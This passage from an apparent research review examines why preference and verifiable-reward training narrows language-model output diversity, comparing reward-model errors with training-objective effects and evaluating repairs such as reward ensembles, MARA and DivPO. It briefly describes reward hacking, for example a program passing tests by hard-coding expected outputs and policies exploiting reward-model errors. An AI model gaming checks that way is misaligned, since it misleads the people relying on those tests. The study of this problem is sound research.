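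| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The shares differ somewhat from those in the paper's text, and the difference is large for MBPP. In the text, 38% of the MBPP loss is described as genuine, but the averages for Instruct suggest that 38% is the part due to removing errors. If so, error removal explains most of the loss on only one of the six tasks, HumanEval.

Even the HumanEval figure is doubtful. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) at least once. The variety among its correct programs is therefore measured on at most 23 problems, probably easy ones, while Instruct's is measured on nearly all 164.

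Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common, a method that improves accuracy only if the model makes different mistakes in different attempts. On the algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

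Post-training can also remove correct answers. On TruthfulQA, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts to 28.5% of the questions, compared with just over 19% for the finished Think and Instruct models. Taking the most common answer made every finished model less accurate, because that answer tended to be the misconception the question was designed to elicit.

Stories and conversations have no answer key, so the loss of variety cannot be split in the same way. The judge rated the finished models' stories above the base model's about 97% of the time, which suggests that some of the lost variety was bad writing. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, as Karouzos and colleagues summarize it, found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs. But the number of effectively different stories per prompt also fell from 6.9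 to 2.6, and comparing stories two at a time does not show whether all the good ones have the same plot.

### Viewpoints lost or gathered into one answer

The finished Think and Instruct models both lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM. They may express fewer opinions, or they may put more opinions into each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) discuss this distinction in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, which Karouzos and colleagues cite for the view that the loss of diversity is just quality control. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives different answers at different times, in proportion to how common each view is, and Overton pluralism if every answer covers the range of reasonable views.

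If a question has four reasonable answers, a chat model that explains all four every time will look less varied than a base model that defends one at a time, even though each of the chat model's responses shows readers more viewpoints. Responses to PRISM averaged 723 words across the 13 models, which is long enough to cover several positions.

In the test for contradictions, a score above 1 means that pairs of answers contradict each other more often than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Instruct's lower score could come from a loss of opposing views or from answers that all present the same balanced survey. Karouzos and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether Think's remaining contradictions reflect different opinions or incoherence, and that their measures do not show which perspectives a model has lost.

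A direct check would be to list every position in the base model's 16 answers and count how many appear in a typical answer from the chat model. The check would also have to distinguish a survey of opinion from an evasion. For example, nearly all of text-davinci-002's answers to a question about bugs were that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves, which sounded open to every view but didn't explain any of them.

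## Whether narrowing occurs without reward-model errors

If reward-model errors cause most of the narrowing, as in the overoptimization account, a policy trained on an error-free reward should keep most of its variety. On the rival accounts, its answers would be narrow anyway.

### Four answers, with and without an error

Suppose the reference policy gives four answers to a prompt equally often. Their true rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, but the reward model wrongly adds 0.5 to the first.

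The first case uses the accurate reward, with β = 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives 2, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 18.50, so the optimal policy gives the four answers 39.9%, 39.9%, 14.7% and 5.4% of the time. The entropy of these shares is 1.173 nats. Exponentiating it gives 3.23, the effective number of answers.

With the error, the rewards divided by β are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the shares become 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7% and 3.2%. The entropy falls to 0.948 nats and the effective number of answers to 2.58. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller β and for the same error on the third answer.

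| Reward used in training | Effective answers, β = 0.5 | Effective answers, β = 0.1 | Average true reward, β = 0.5 | Average true reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 4 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accurate | 3.23 | 2.04 | 0.872 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 too high for the first answer | 2.58 | 1.04 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 too high for the third answer | 3.42 | 3.00 | 0.797 | 0.833 |

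At β = 0.1, the accurate reward reduces four answers to about two by almost eliminating the worse ones. The error on the first answer then reduces the two equally good answers to one. Even when every number is known, the error's share of the loss depends on whether the loss is measured as a difference or a ratio. As a difference, the error accounts for 1 of the 2.96 answers lost, or about a third. As a ratio, the accurate reward halves the number of answers and the error halves it again, so each accounts for half of the loss.

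Moving the error to the third answer reverses its effect. The third answer now ties with the two best, so the policy keeps all three. The policy's outputs are more varied than under the accurate reward, but a third of them are worse than the best available answers.

The error on the first answer slightly raises the average true reward at a given β, because the wider gaps in score push the policy harder towards an answer that is as good as any other. The average true reward never falls as β shrinks, so this is not overoptimization in the strict sense, even though the error removed half of the remaining variety.

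*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five outputs and two flawed rewards whose largest errors are the same size. The first overrates two rare, bad outputs, and optimizing it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before lowering it again. The second gives its largest bonus to an output that is already common, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start. Hard optimization of either reward concentrates on a single output. The size of an error is therefore a poor predictor of the order in which quality and variety decline.

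### Variety among correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes close to optimizing an accurate reward, because there is no learned scorer with errors to exploit. Measuring variety in such training requires deciding when two correct answers are really different. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) did this with ModeBench, a benchmark of problems that have several valid solutions. Automatic checks identify which solution an answer uses. In graph colouring, for example, each valid colouring counts as one solution, however the model words it. The other problems involve arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra, and choosing ingredients under constraints.

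They measured variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, which is one minus the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used. The measure excludes wrong answers, so it cannot fall merely because they disappear.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO and two related methods on each of the five kinds of problem, with five random seeds. On new problems, variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. The drop was sharpest in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

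Every correct answer earned the same reward, so differences in reward cannot explain the collapse. The KL-penalized optimum would also have kept the correct solutions in their original proportions. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, and add that a solution that has become rare is hard to recover. Training can reinforce a solution only if it appears among the sampled attempts. A solution that the policy uses 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts, and one that it uses 0.1% of the time appears in 1.6% of them.

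Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, give a different explanation for the same kind of collapse. They argue that GRPO implicitly minimizes reverse KL to a target distribution in which each answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Without a bonus for randomness, they say, this target puts all its probability on the single highest-reward solution. That is correct if one solution is strictly best, as in many of the routing problems they studied, but if several tie for the highest reward, the limiting target gives them equal probability. The argument therefore does not explain the collapse on ModeBench, where all correct answers tie.

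d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models without training them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the first three of ModeBench's five difficulty levels, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The most varied open model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 57% on this measure, although it answered only 27% of its problems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 valid colourings for 128 of the harder graph problems, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Developers train such models in many ways, so these results show how narrow current models can be on problems with exact answers, but not which stage made them so.

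### Coverage of hard problems

Studies of mathematical reasoning more often measure Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model can lose rare solutions with almost no effect on its single-attempt accuracy (Pass@1). If its chance of solving a hard problem falls from 1% to 0.1%, Pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point, but Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, falls from 92% to 23%.

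*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on competition problems. The researchers made 20 passes through the training set, with eight attempts at each problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average Pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on a separate test set stayed at about 72%.

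Chen and colleagues think most updates in such training cannot expand the range of problems the model can solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one. Further training on the problem can only make success more frequent and concentrate it on the solutions the model already favours. In a supporting experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and Pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on difficult tests. Training on problems with higher success rates produced larger declines.

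Chen and colleagues use these results to dispute Yue and colleagues (2025), who took the fall in Pass@k as evidence that this kind of training does not extend a model's reasoning ability. Chen and colleagues found that the model became able to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Both groups accept that coverage falls under a reward with no learned scorer, which is the finding that matters for variety. However, Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because it can fall when a model loses its only route to a correct answer and can stay high when a model that had ten routes keeps just one.

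The narrowing also spreads to problems the model has not learned to solve. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on verifiable problems and counted the different final answers they gave. Training reduced this number on average across all problems, and by even more on problems the models had not solved. The drop on unsolved problems cannot come from replacing wrong answers with right ones. The paper suggests that when models learn to concentrate on fewer answers to solved problems, this carries over to the rest.

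If a reward model gives extra reward for a feature such as a stock phrase, answers to unrelated prompts can become alike. But similarity across prompts doesn't prove that the reward model does this, because a habit of answering with little variation can also spread from one prompt to another when the reward has no errors.

### How far these results apply

Automatic checks are not always accurate. A program can pass a limited set of tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and a check of only the final number accepts a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey that includes rule-based rewards, describes reward hacking as a pervasive failure in this field. Errors in the reward can also narrow outputs directly. If a check rejects correct answers because their layout is unexpected, the model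 will learn to use one layout.

However, gaming is an unlikely explanation for the graph-colouring results, because the check tests exactly what makes a colouring valid, which is that no two connected points share a colour. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' examples, a problem has six valid colourings, but one came to dominate as training continued and accuracy rose. At least for problems like this, variety can collapse even when the reward measures correctness exactly.

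The amount of narrowing may be quite different in stories or conversation. Correct proofs all earn the same reward, but two stories rarely do, so open-ended writing might narrow more even when the scores are accurate. There are also reasons to expect less narrowing. The ModeBench runs made eight passes through a few hundred problems of a single type, while a general chat model trains on a much wider mixture. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 also lost little variety, though most of them had changed little in other ways. The mathematical results establish that a collapse can occur without reward errors, but they don't show how much of the narrowing in a model trained on human preferences would occur without them.

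### Supervised, best-of-n and RLHF models compared

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared three ways of summarizing Reddit posts with language models. The first used a supervised model trained on about 120,000 posts with summaries. The other two also used the same reward model, trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. One used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, and the other used it to train the supervised model further with PPO at a KL weight of 0.05.

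When GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written references, it preferred the best-of-16 summaries most often, followed by the RLHF model's and then the supervised model's. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were slightly less varied than the supervised model's, but the best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's in both wording and meaning.

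Best-of-16 and PPO used a reward model with the same errors, but only PPO reduced variety across posts, so the presence of errors alone cannot explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues likewise conclude that the drop is not purely due to using a reward model. PPO may have exploited errors that were out of reach with only 16 samples, or its own updates may have narrowed the outputs, as they could with an accurate reward. Comparing the two methods at equal reward would help separate these explanations, but not completely.

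The RLHF model lost the most diversity among summaries of the same post, but Kirk and colleagues reported that measurement only for the RLHF and supervised models. The same measurement for best-of-16 sampling would help explain the loss. If picking high-scoring summaries also left little variety for each post, the likely cause would be the scores themselves; otherwise, it would be the training method.

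If the reward model mistakenly favoured some stylistic feature, summaries of different posts should have become more alike, but that effect was small. These measures may have missed some growth in stylistic similarity, because summaries of different posts differ in subject whatever their style. The larger loss of diversity among summaries of the same post could have come from errors specific to each post, or from an accurate reward that strongly favoured one way of summarizing each post. None of the models differed meaningfully on the test for contradictions.

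Kirk and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a stronger KL penalty made the RLHF model perform worse and reduced variety among summaries of the same post. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that variety should eventually rise as the penalty grows, because an extremely strong penalty would keep the policy identical to the supervised model, which is more varied. Real training runs may have been far from that optimum.

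Later experiments with exact rewards showed the opposite relationship. When d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the KL penalty for a model with half a billion parameters, a stronger penalty preserved more variety, but the model solved fewer problems. Wang and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their path-finding study. The 2023 result is a good reason not to assume that a KL penalty protects variety, but it does not show that penalties generally reduce it.

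Kirk and colleagues found no such loss in instruction following, but they suspect this is because their metrics, designed for outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on long answers. Their clear evidence of narrowing therefore comes from one task.

### Whether variety falls before the gold reward peaks

The timing of the narrowing provides a partial test of the overoptimization account. If answers have already narrowed when the gold reward peaks, overoptimization in the strict sense cannot have narrowed them, but reward-model errors may still have done so.

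The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means harder optimization, and suppose all answers start out equally likely. As λ increases, the policy's entropy and its average gold reward change at these rates:

Change in entropy = −λ · Var(proxy)

Change in gold reward = Cov(gold, proxy)

The variance and covariance are those of the scores under the current policy. Entropy starts to fall as soon as λ is above zero, provided that the proxy scores differ at all. The gold reward keeps rising for as long as better answers still tend to get higher scores. With this starting point, some variety must disappear before the gold peak whether the proxy is accurate or not. (If the reference policy strongly favours low-scoring answers, variety can rise at first.)

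In the four-answer example, adding 0.5 to the first answer's score never makes the gold reward fall, so all the damage comes before any peak. The timing is reversed if the reward model instead adds 0.6 to the third answer, which then scores 1.1 and beats the two that are really best.

| β | Average true reward | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.63 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.79 | 3.15 |
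| 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Here the true reward peaks near β = 0.33, and most of the collapse comes afterwards, as the policy converges on an answer with a true reward of only 0.5. A loss of variety after the peak would therefore be good evidence that the policy is exploiting reward-model errors, but an earlier loss could also have another cause.

None of the available studies measured both variety and gold reward throughout the same preference-training run. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models. Their RLHF model was still better than the supervised model according to GPT-4, so narrowing had occurred without cancelling the gain in quality, but quality might have peaked before or after the point where training stopped. Raychev and colleagues recorded the training judge's rating and the gold rating throughout story training. For one policy trained with a reasoning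 judge, the judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. They did not report how variety changed over those steps. They did notice a shared opening line, but in stories from another run at its peak gold rating.

The path-finding experiment shows more of the sequence of events, though with an exact reward. When Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the number of different correct paths in 100 attempts fell even while accuracy was improving, and eventually reached one. Accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined as variety ran out. This rise and fall resembled that of the gold reward in the overoptimization experiments, even though the reward contained no errors. In Lambert's terms this is overfitting, since accuracy on the training problems stayed high. A decline in measured quality can thus follow from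 a loss of variety, whereas the overoptimization account assumes the reverse order.

### Training matched policies on gold and proxy rewards

Researchers could distinguish narrowing caused by reward-model errors from narrowing that occurs even with an accurate reward by training two copies of the same policy, one on a gold reward and the other on a proxy learned from it, and measuring how varied each copy's outputs are. No published experiment appears to have done all of this, although some come close.

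*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares policies trained directly on the true reward with policies trained on proxy rewards. During the first few passes through the data, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. The paper compares the policies' rewards and KL divergence, but not the variety of their outputs.

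*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares the diversity of outputs from policies trained with PPO on different proxy rewards. The researchers built these rewards by hand from features such as length and scored the results with a gold reward model every 500 steps. Rewarding length alone did not steadily raise the gold score. Because the diversity comparison is between proxies, it cannot be used to estimate how much variety an accurate reward would have removed.

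A decisive experiment would start with one reference policy and a gold reward model. Researchers would use the gold model to label comparisons and train several proxies on different amounts of that data. They would then train copies of the policy on the gold reward and on each proxy, using the same method, β, prompts and number of steps, over several random seeds. At regular intervals, they would measure the gold reward and the variety of style, content and stance, both within and across prompts. Suppose the reference policy effectively writes eight different stories for a prompt, the gold-trained policy four, and a proxy-trained policy three. Reward errors would then account for one of the five stories lost, and training on the gold reward would account for the other four. If errors matter, the proxy-trained policies should get closer to the gold-trained one as the proxies improve.

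The two rewards would need comparable scales. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that a reward's variance under the initial policy strongly predicts how fast training raises that reward, and the entropy formula above shows that this variance also controls how fast variety falls. A proxy with widely spread scores would therefore narrow the policy more at the same β, even if it ranked every answer correctly. The labels that Gao and colleagues used could easily cause this problem because they always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fits such labels best by making the score gaps as large as possible. Drawing each label at random, with the probability that the formula gives for the gold scores, would keep the proxy's gaps on the same scale as the gold reward's.

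Researchers could also score a large sample of answers from the reference policy with each reward and reweight the answers by exp(r/β), as Aouad and colleagues did to imitate an ideal policy. The reweighted samples would show how narrow the optimal policy is for each reward. If the gold-trained policy were narrower than its reweighted sample, the extra narrowing would come from the training process, as it seems to in ModeBench.

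This design's weak point is that the gold reward model is itself a network with errors. A policy trained on it might collapse onto outputs that only the gold model scores highly, and researchers could mistake that collapse for narrowing under an accurate reward. Human ratings of the final answers could reveal this. ModeBench avoids the problem because its checks supply a true reward. Researchers could train a reward model on examples the checks had marked right or wrong, optimize one policy against that model and another against the checks, and compare how many different correct solutions each policy still uses. This experiment would be inexpensive and its gold reward would be indisputable, but it would not show how much variety an accurate reward removes from stories and conversation.

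## Which repairs restore variety

Without matched policies trained on gold and proxy rewards, the next best evidence comes from attempts to fix the narrowing. Some researchers have tried to make the reward more accurate, and others have changed the training objective. If reward-model errors cause most of the narrowing, a more accurate reward should make answers better and more varied, even with the same training method and β. If the objective causes it, a more accurate reward should improve answers without making them much more varied, and variety should return only when the objective targets a different distribution.

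A better reward would also restore little variety under the other two views. If raters' preferences are narrow, a reward model that copies them more accurately will be narrow too. If supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety, it did so before the reward had any influence.

### The repairs compared

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Two methods from 2024, ODIN and InfoRM, are designed to discard misleading information inside a single reward model. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) corrected the reward for an image generator.

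Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, and Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, change what the model is trained toward, but neither corrects the reward model's errors.

| Repair | What it changes | Effect on gold reward or preference | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | Reward: combines five models | Best-of-n gold reward about 30% higher, or 75% with noisy labels | Not measured |
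| Ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Reward: combines five models, some with separate pretraining | Better than single models, but some exploitation remains | Formulaic answer formats survive |
| ODIN and InfoRM | Reward: filters out length or other irrelevant information | Both reported better policies | Not among their main results |
| Image correction (Chen and colleagues) | Reward: shifts how the model represents the prompt | People chose its images 48% of the time, among five models | Higher on four measures |
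| MARA | Objective: equal probability for all good answers | Higher score from a second reward model | More distinct answers, but no gain in variety of meaning |
| DivPO | Objective: prefers rare good answers | Reward-model score 6.4% below DPO on word lists | 74.6% more varied than DPO on word lists |

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble of reward models should restore variety if its members make different mistakes. Suppose raters like two answers equally, the reference policy gives them equally often, and a typical reward model mistakenly scores them 0.5 points apart. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours one answer by about 148 to 1. Averaging five models with independent errors shrinks the typical gap to 0.22 points and the odds to about 9 to 1. If all five make the same mistake, the gap stays at 0.5 points and the odds stay at about 148 to 1.

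Averaging can also fail when a single model is badly wrong. Suppose four models give a padded answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 3, while all five give a concise answer 1.3. The padded answer has the higher average, 1.4. Coste and colleagues tested two rules that are more cautious than averaging. One uses the lowest score, which is 1 for the padded answer. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance between models from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the padded answer gets 1.08. The concise answer still gets 1.3 under both rules, so it ranks higher.

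A later study repeated the 2022 scaling experiment with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

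In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This combination did not noticeably lower the gold reward, whereas in the 2022 experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its final gold reward was much lower.

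A more reliable reward lets developers use a smaller β, which magnifies the effect of every remaining score gap. A developer who repairs the reward and then optimizes it harder may get better but less varied answers. Testing whether reward errors narrow outputs therefore requires holding β fixed.

Eisenstein and colleagues looked more closely at whether reward models make the same mistakes. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which produced 25 reward models of each size per task. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

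Two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. They also disagreed more after a policy had trained against one of them. The top-scoring answer therefore seems to depend largely on the particular reward model. An ensemble could reduce this kind of error, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in fine-tuning.

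But Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all members of an ensemble shared. Their assistants overused formulaic answer formats when trained for helpfulness. Their summarizers wrote too much when trained for summary quality and too little when trained for factual accuracy. Ensembles did not prevent these shifts, so they may preserve variety among answers to one prompt while doing little to reduce the uniform style across prompts that critics most often blame on reward errors.

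### Removing a known bias

ODIN targets one error that reward models share, a bias toward longer answers. It trains two outputs on top of the same network, one to track answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with length, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. This should stop a policy from padding its answers, but it may not make them more varied, because a length bonus can lengthen answers without making them more alike.

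InfoRM, a more general repair, adds an information bottleneck to the reward model. This is a training penalty that discourages the model's internal representation of an answer from keeping information that does not help predict preferences. The penalty should remove features that are irrelevant in the training comparisons, but there is no obvious reason it would remove a shortcut such as jargon, which helps predict which answer raters chose.

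Developers can also change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues brought reward models closer to human judgements of jargon and vagueness by training them on flipped pairs, but they did not train a policy with those reward models. The error account needs evidence that a language model's answers became more varied because its reward became more accurate, and none of these methods has provided it.

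### The image-generation study

Chen and colleagues came closer to this result with images. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, against HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on human preferences. The reward model tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures, and training against it made images of different subjects look alike. The researchers call this preference mode collapse and attribute it to over-optimization of the reward model's biases.

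HPS-v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into vectors and scores how well they match. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. They learned a correction vector b for the prompt's vector e in two stages, instead of choosing such words by hand.

In the first stage, they froze the image generator and computed two shifted prompt vectors, e + b and e − b, each rescaled to unit length. They then extended the line from the second vector to the first by half its length and used the endpoint in place of the original prompt vector. Over 3,000 steps, they adjusted b to raise the scores of the generator's existing images. In the second stage, they froze b and trained the generator on the corrected score.

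The most useful test adds this correction to DanceGRPO, an existing method for training image generators, without changing the algorithm or its settings. The next table gives the results. Face similarity is the average similarity between portraits, so a lower number means more variety. In the last three columns, higher numbers mean more variety.

| | Original reward score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
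|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Ordinary training reduced all four kinds of variety. Training with the correction left the model at least as varied as it was before training on every measure, as the error account predicts when only the reward changes.

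However, the corrected run raised the original reward by only 0.009 points, versus 0.051 for ordinary training. It also scored close to the starting model on aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, and correct placement of objects. Some of the variety may have survived because the generator changed less, as it would under a stronger KL penalty. But this cannot fully explain the result, because style, layout and tone became more varied than before training. Comparing runs at equal distance from the starting model would help separate the effect of the correction from the effect of changing less.

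The researchers learned the correction without human labels, so it is also unclear how far it removes errors that people identify. The first stage searches for a vector that gives high scores to images the generator already makes, so the correction may work partly by increasing the reward for those images.

Twenty evaluators compared images from five models for 100 prompts and chose the image from the researchers' full method as best overall 48.2% of the time. In a separate study of variety, they chose it most often for faces, styles, layouts and tones. But the researchers trained the generator for only 20 steps with their own method, compared with 300 for two baselines, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. A third baseline, SRPO, also ran for 20 steps and kept much more variety than those two. The user studies therefore can't separate the benefit of the correction from that of shorter training.

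The study makes it plausible that reward-model errors also narrow the outputs of language models. With both images and text, a reward model learns from human choices, and optimization can spread a feature it overrates across unrelated prompts. Gloss in pictures is like bold text or a cheerful opening in chat because each can appear whatever the subject is.

The comparison with image models is weaker for content and stance. Only the layout measure compares several images for the same prompt. The others compare images for different prompts, many of which request a certain face, style or tone, so they partly measure whether the model still follows instructions. More varied lighting in images also cannot show whether a language model would write a wider range of plots. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning on other models' answers as well, and correcting the reward would not restore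 the variety lost at that stage.

### MARA, step by step

Changing the objective can be as simple as weakening the KL penalty or replacing it with another kind. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, says that such changes can widen the range of solutions but often lead to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy. MARA instead keeps the penalty and changes the rewards of good answers:

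1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model or automatic check scores them.
2. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. With a learned reward model, GX-Chen and colleagues used an upper percentile of the scores.
3. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
4. Each good answer y receives a new reward, while the rewards of the others stay the same:

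new r(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

5. Training then proceeds as usual with the new rewards.

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for common answers. Putting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_ref(y) · exp(new r(y) / β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z) / β)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every good answer gets the same probability. Suppose the reference policy uses two correct methods 30% and 2% of the time. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the rare method's reward by 0.1 · log 15, or 0.27. The optimal policy then uses each method half the time, instead of using the common one about 94% of the time.

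This example counts each method as one answer, but in real text each exact sequence of words is a separate answer. Making all good texts equally likely therefore does not guarantee that all good ideas are equally likely. A joke with many acceptable wordings gets a higher total probability than one with few, and long answers may also gain because there are many more of them.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on the choice between 1 and 2, where ordinary training had nearly always collapsed to one number. Many MARA runs gave both numbers almost equally often and still learned the required format. An automatic check supplied the reward, so the result shows that changing the objective can restore variety even when reward-model errors didn't cause the loss.

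The result was less clear for Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model trained with a learned reward model. Out of ten answers to each creative question, MARA gave 4.14 distinct answers with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward KL penalty, compared with 3.88 for ordinary RLOO and 4.01 before training. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain stands out from the noise.

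Both versions produced more varied wording than ordinary training. But embedding distance, which measures variety of meaning, was 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as after ordinary training and below the starting model's 0.220. GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA on their project page as improving diversity without losing quality, which fits the number experiment better than this one. An objective that spreads probability over texts would be expected to vary wording more than meaning, but the experiment did not test whether this explains the result.

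MARA also scored higher than RLOO on a second reward model that was not used in training. The forward version scored 1.60 and the reverse version 1.45, compared with 1.28 for RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.1. This is possibly because MARA ignores score differences among answers above the threshold, and some of those differences are errors. However, both reward models belong to the Skywork family, so they may share errors that this comparison cannot detect.

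### Diverse Preference Optimization

Ordinary DPO on a model's own answers usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In DivPO, Lanchantin and colleagues instead form a group of good answers and a group of bad ones. They mark the most unusual good answer as preferred and the most typical bad answer as rejected, then train with the ordinary DPO loss.

A setting called ρ controls the size of the groups of good and bad answers. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, answers scoring at least 0.17 count as good and answers scoring at most 0.13 count as bad. At ρ = 0, the method is identical to ordinary DPO. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, it contains rare words, or another language model judges it to be different.

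The researchers first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's name, city and occupation. They rewarded any answer in the right format, so the task had no learned reward model to exploit. The next table gives the share of distinct values among the valid answers in 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes. The last column multiplies this share by the number of valid answers.

| Training | Valid answers | Distinct values, share | Distinct values, number |
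|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,000 |
| DPO on fresh answers | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO on fresh answers | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

The share of distinct values tends to fall as a sample grows, so the counts matter too. DPO on a fixed set of answers appears to reduce variety when measured by share, but the model gave almost twice as many distinct values as before. DPO on fresh answers did narrow the outputs, since the model gave twice as many valid answers but fewer distinct values. DivPO reversed this loss. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points, and the share of distinct values was more than six times as high.

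In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a learned reward model, ArmoRM, scored the lists. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 13.6% more varied than the starting model's and 74.6% more varied than DPO's, which implies that DPO had removed about a third of the starting model's variety. DivPO's average reward was 39.6% above the starting model's but 6.4% below DPO's. ArmoRM both guided the training and measured the quality, so DivPO's lower score does not necessarily mean that people would like its lists less.

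The gains were smaller for full stories, which the original Llama model wrote from the word lists.

| Source of the word lists | Different words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

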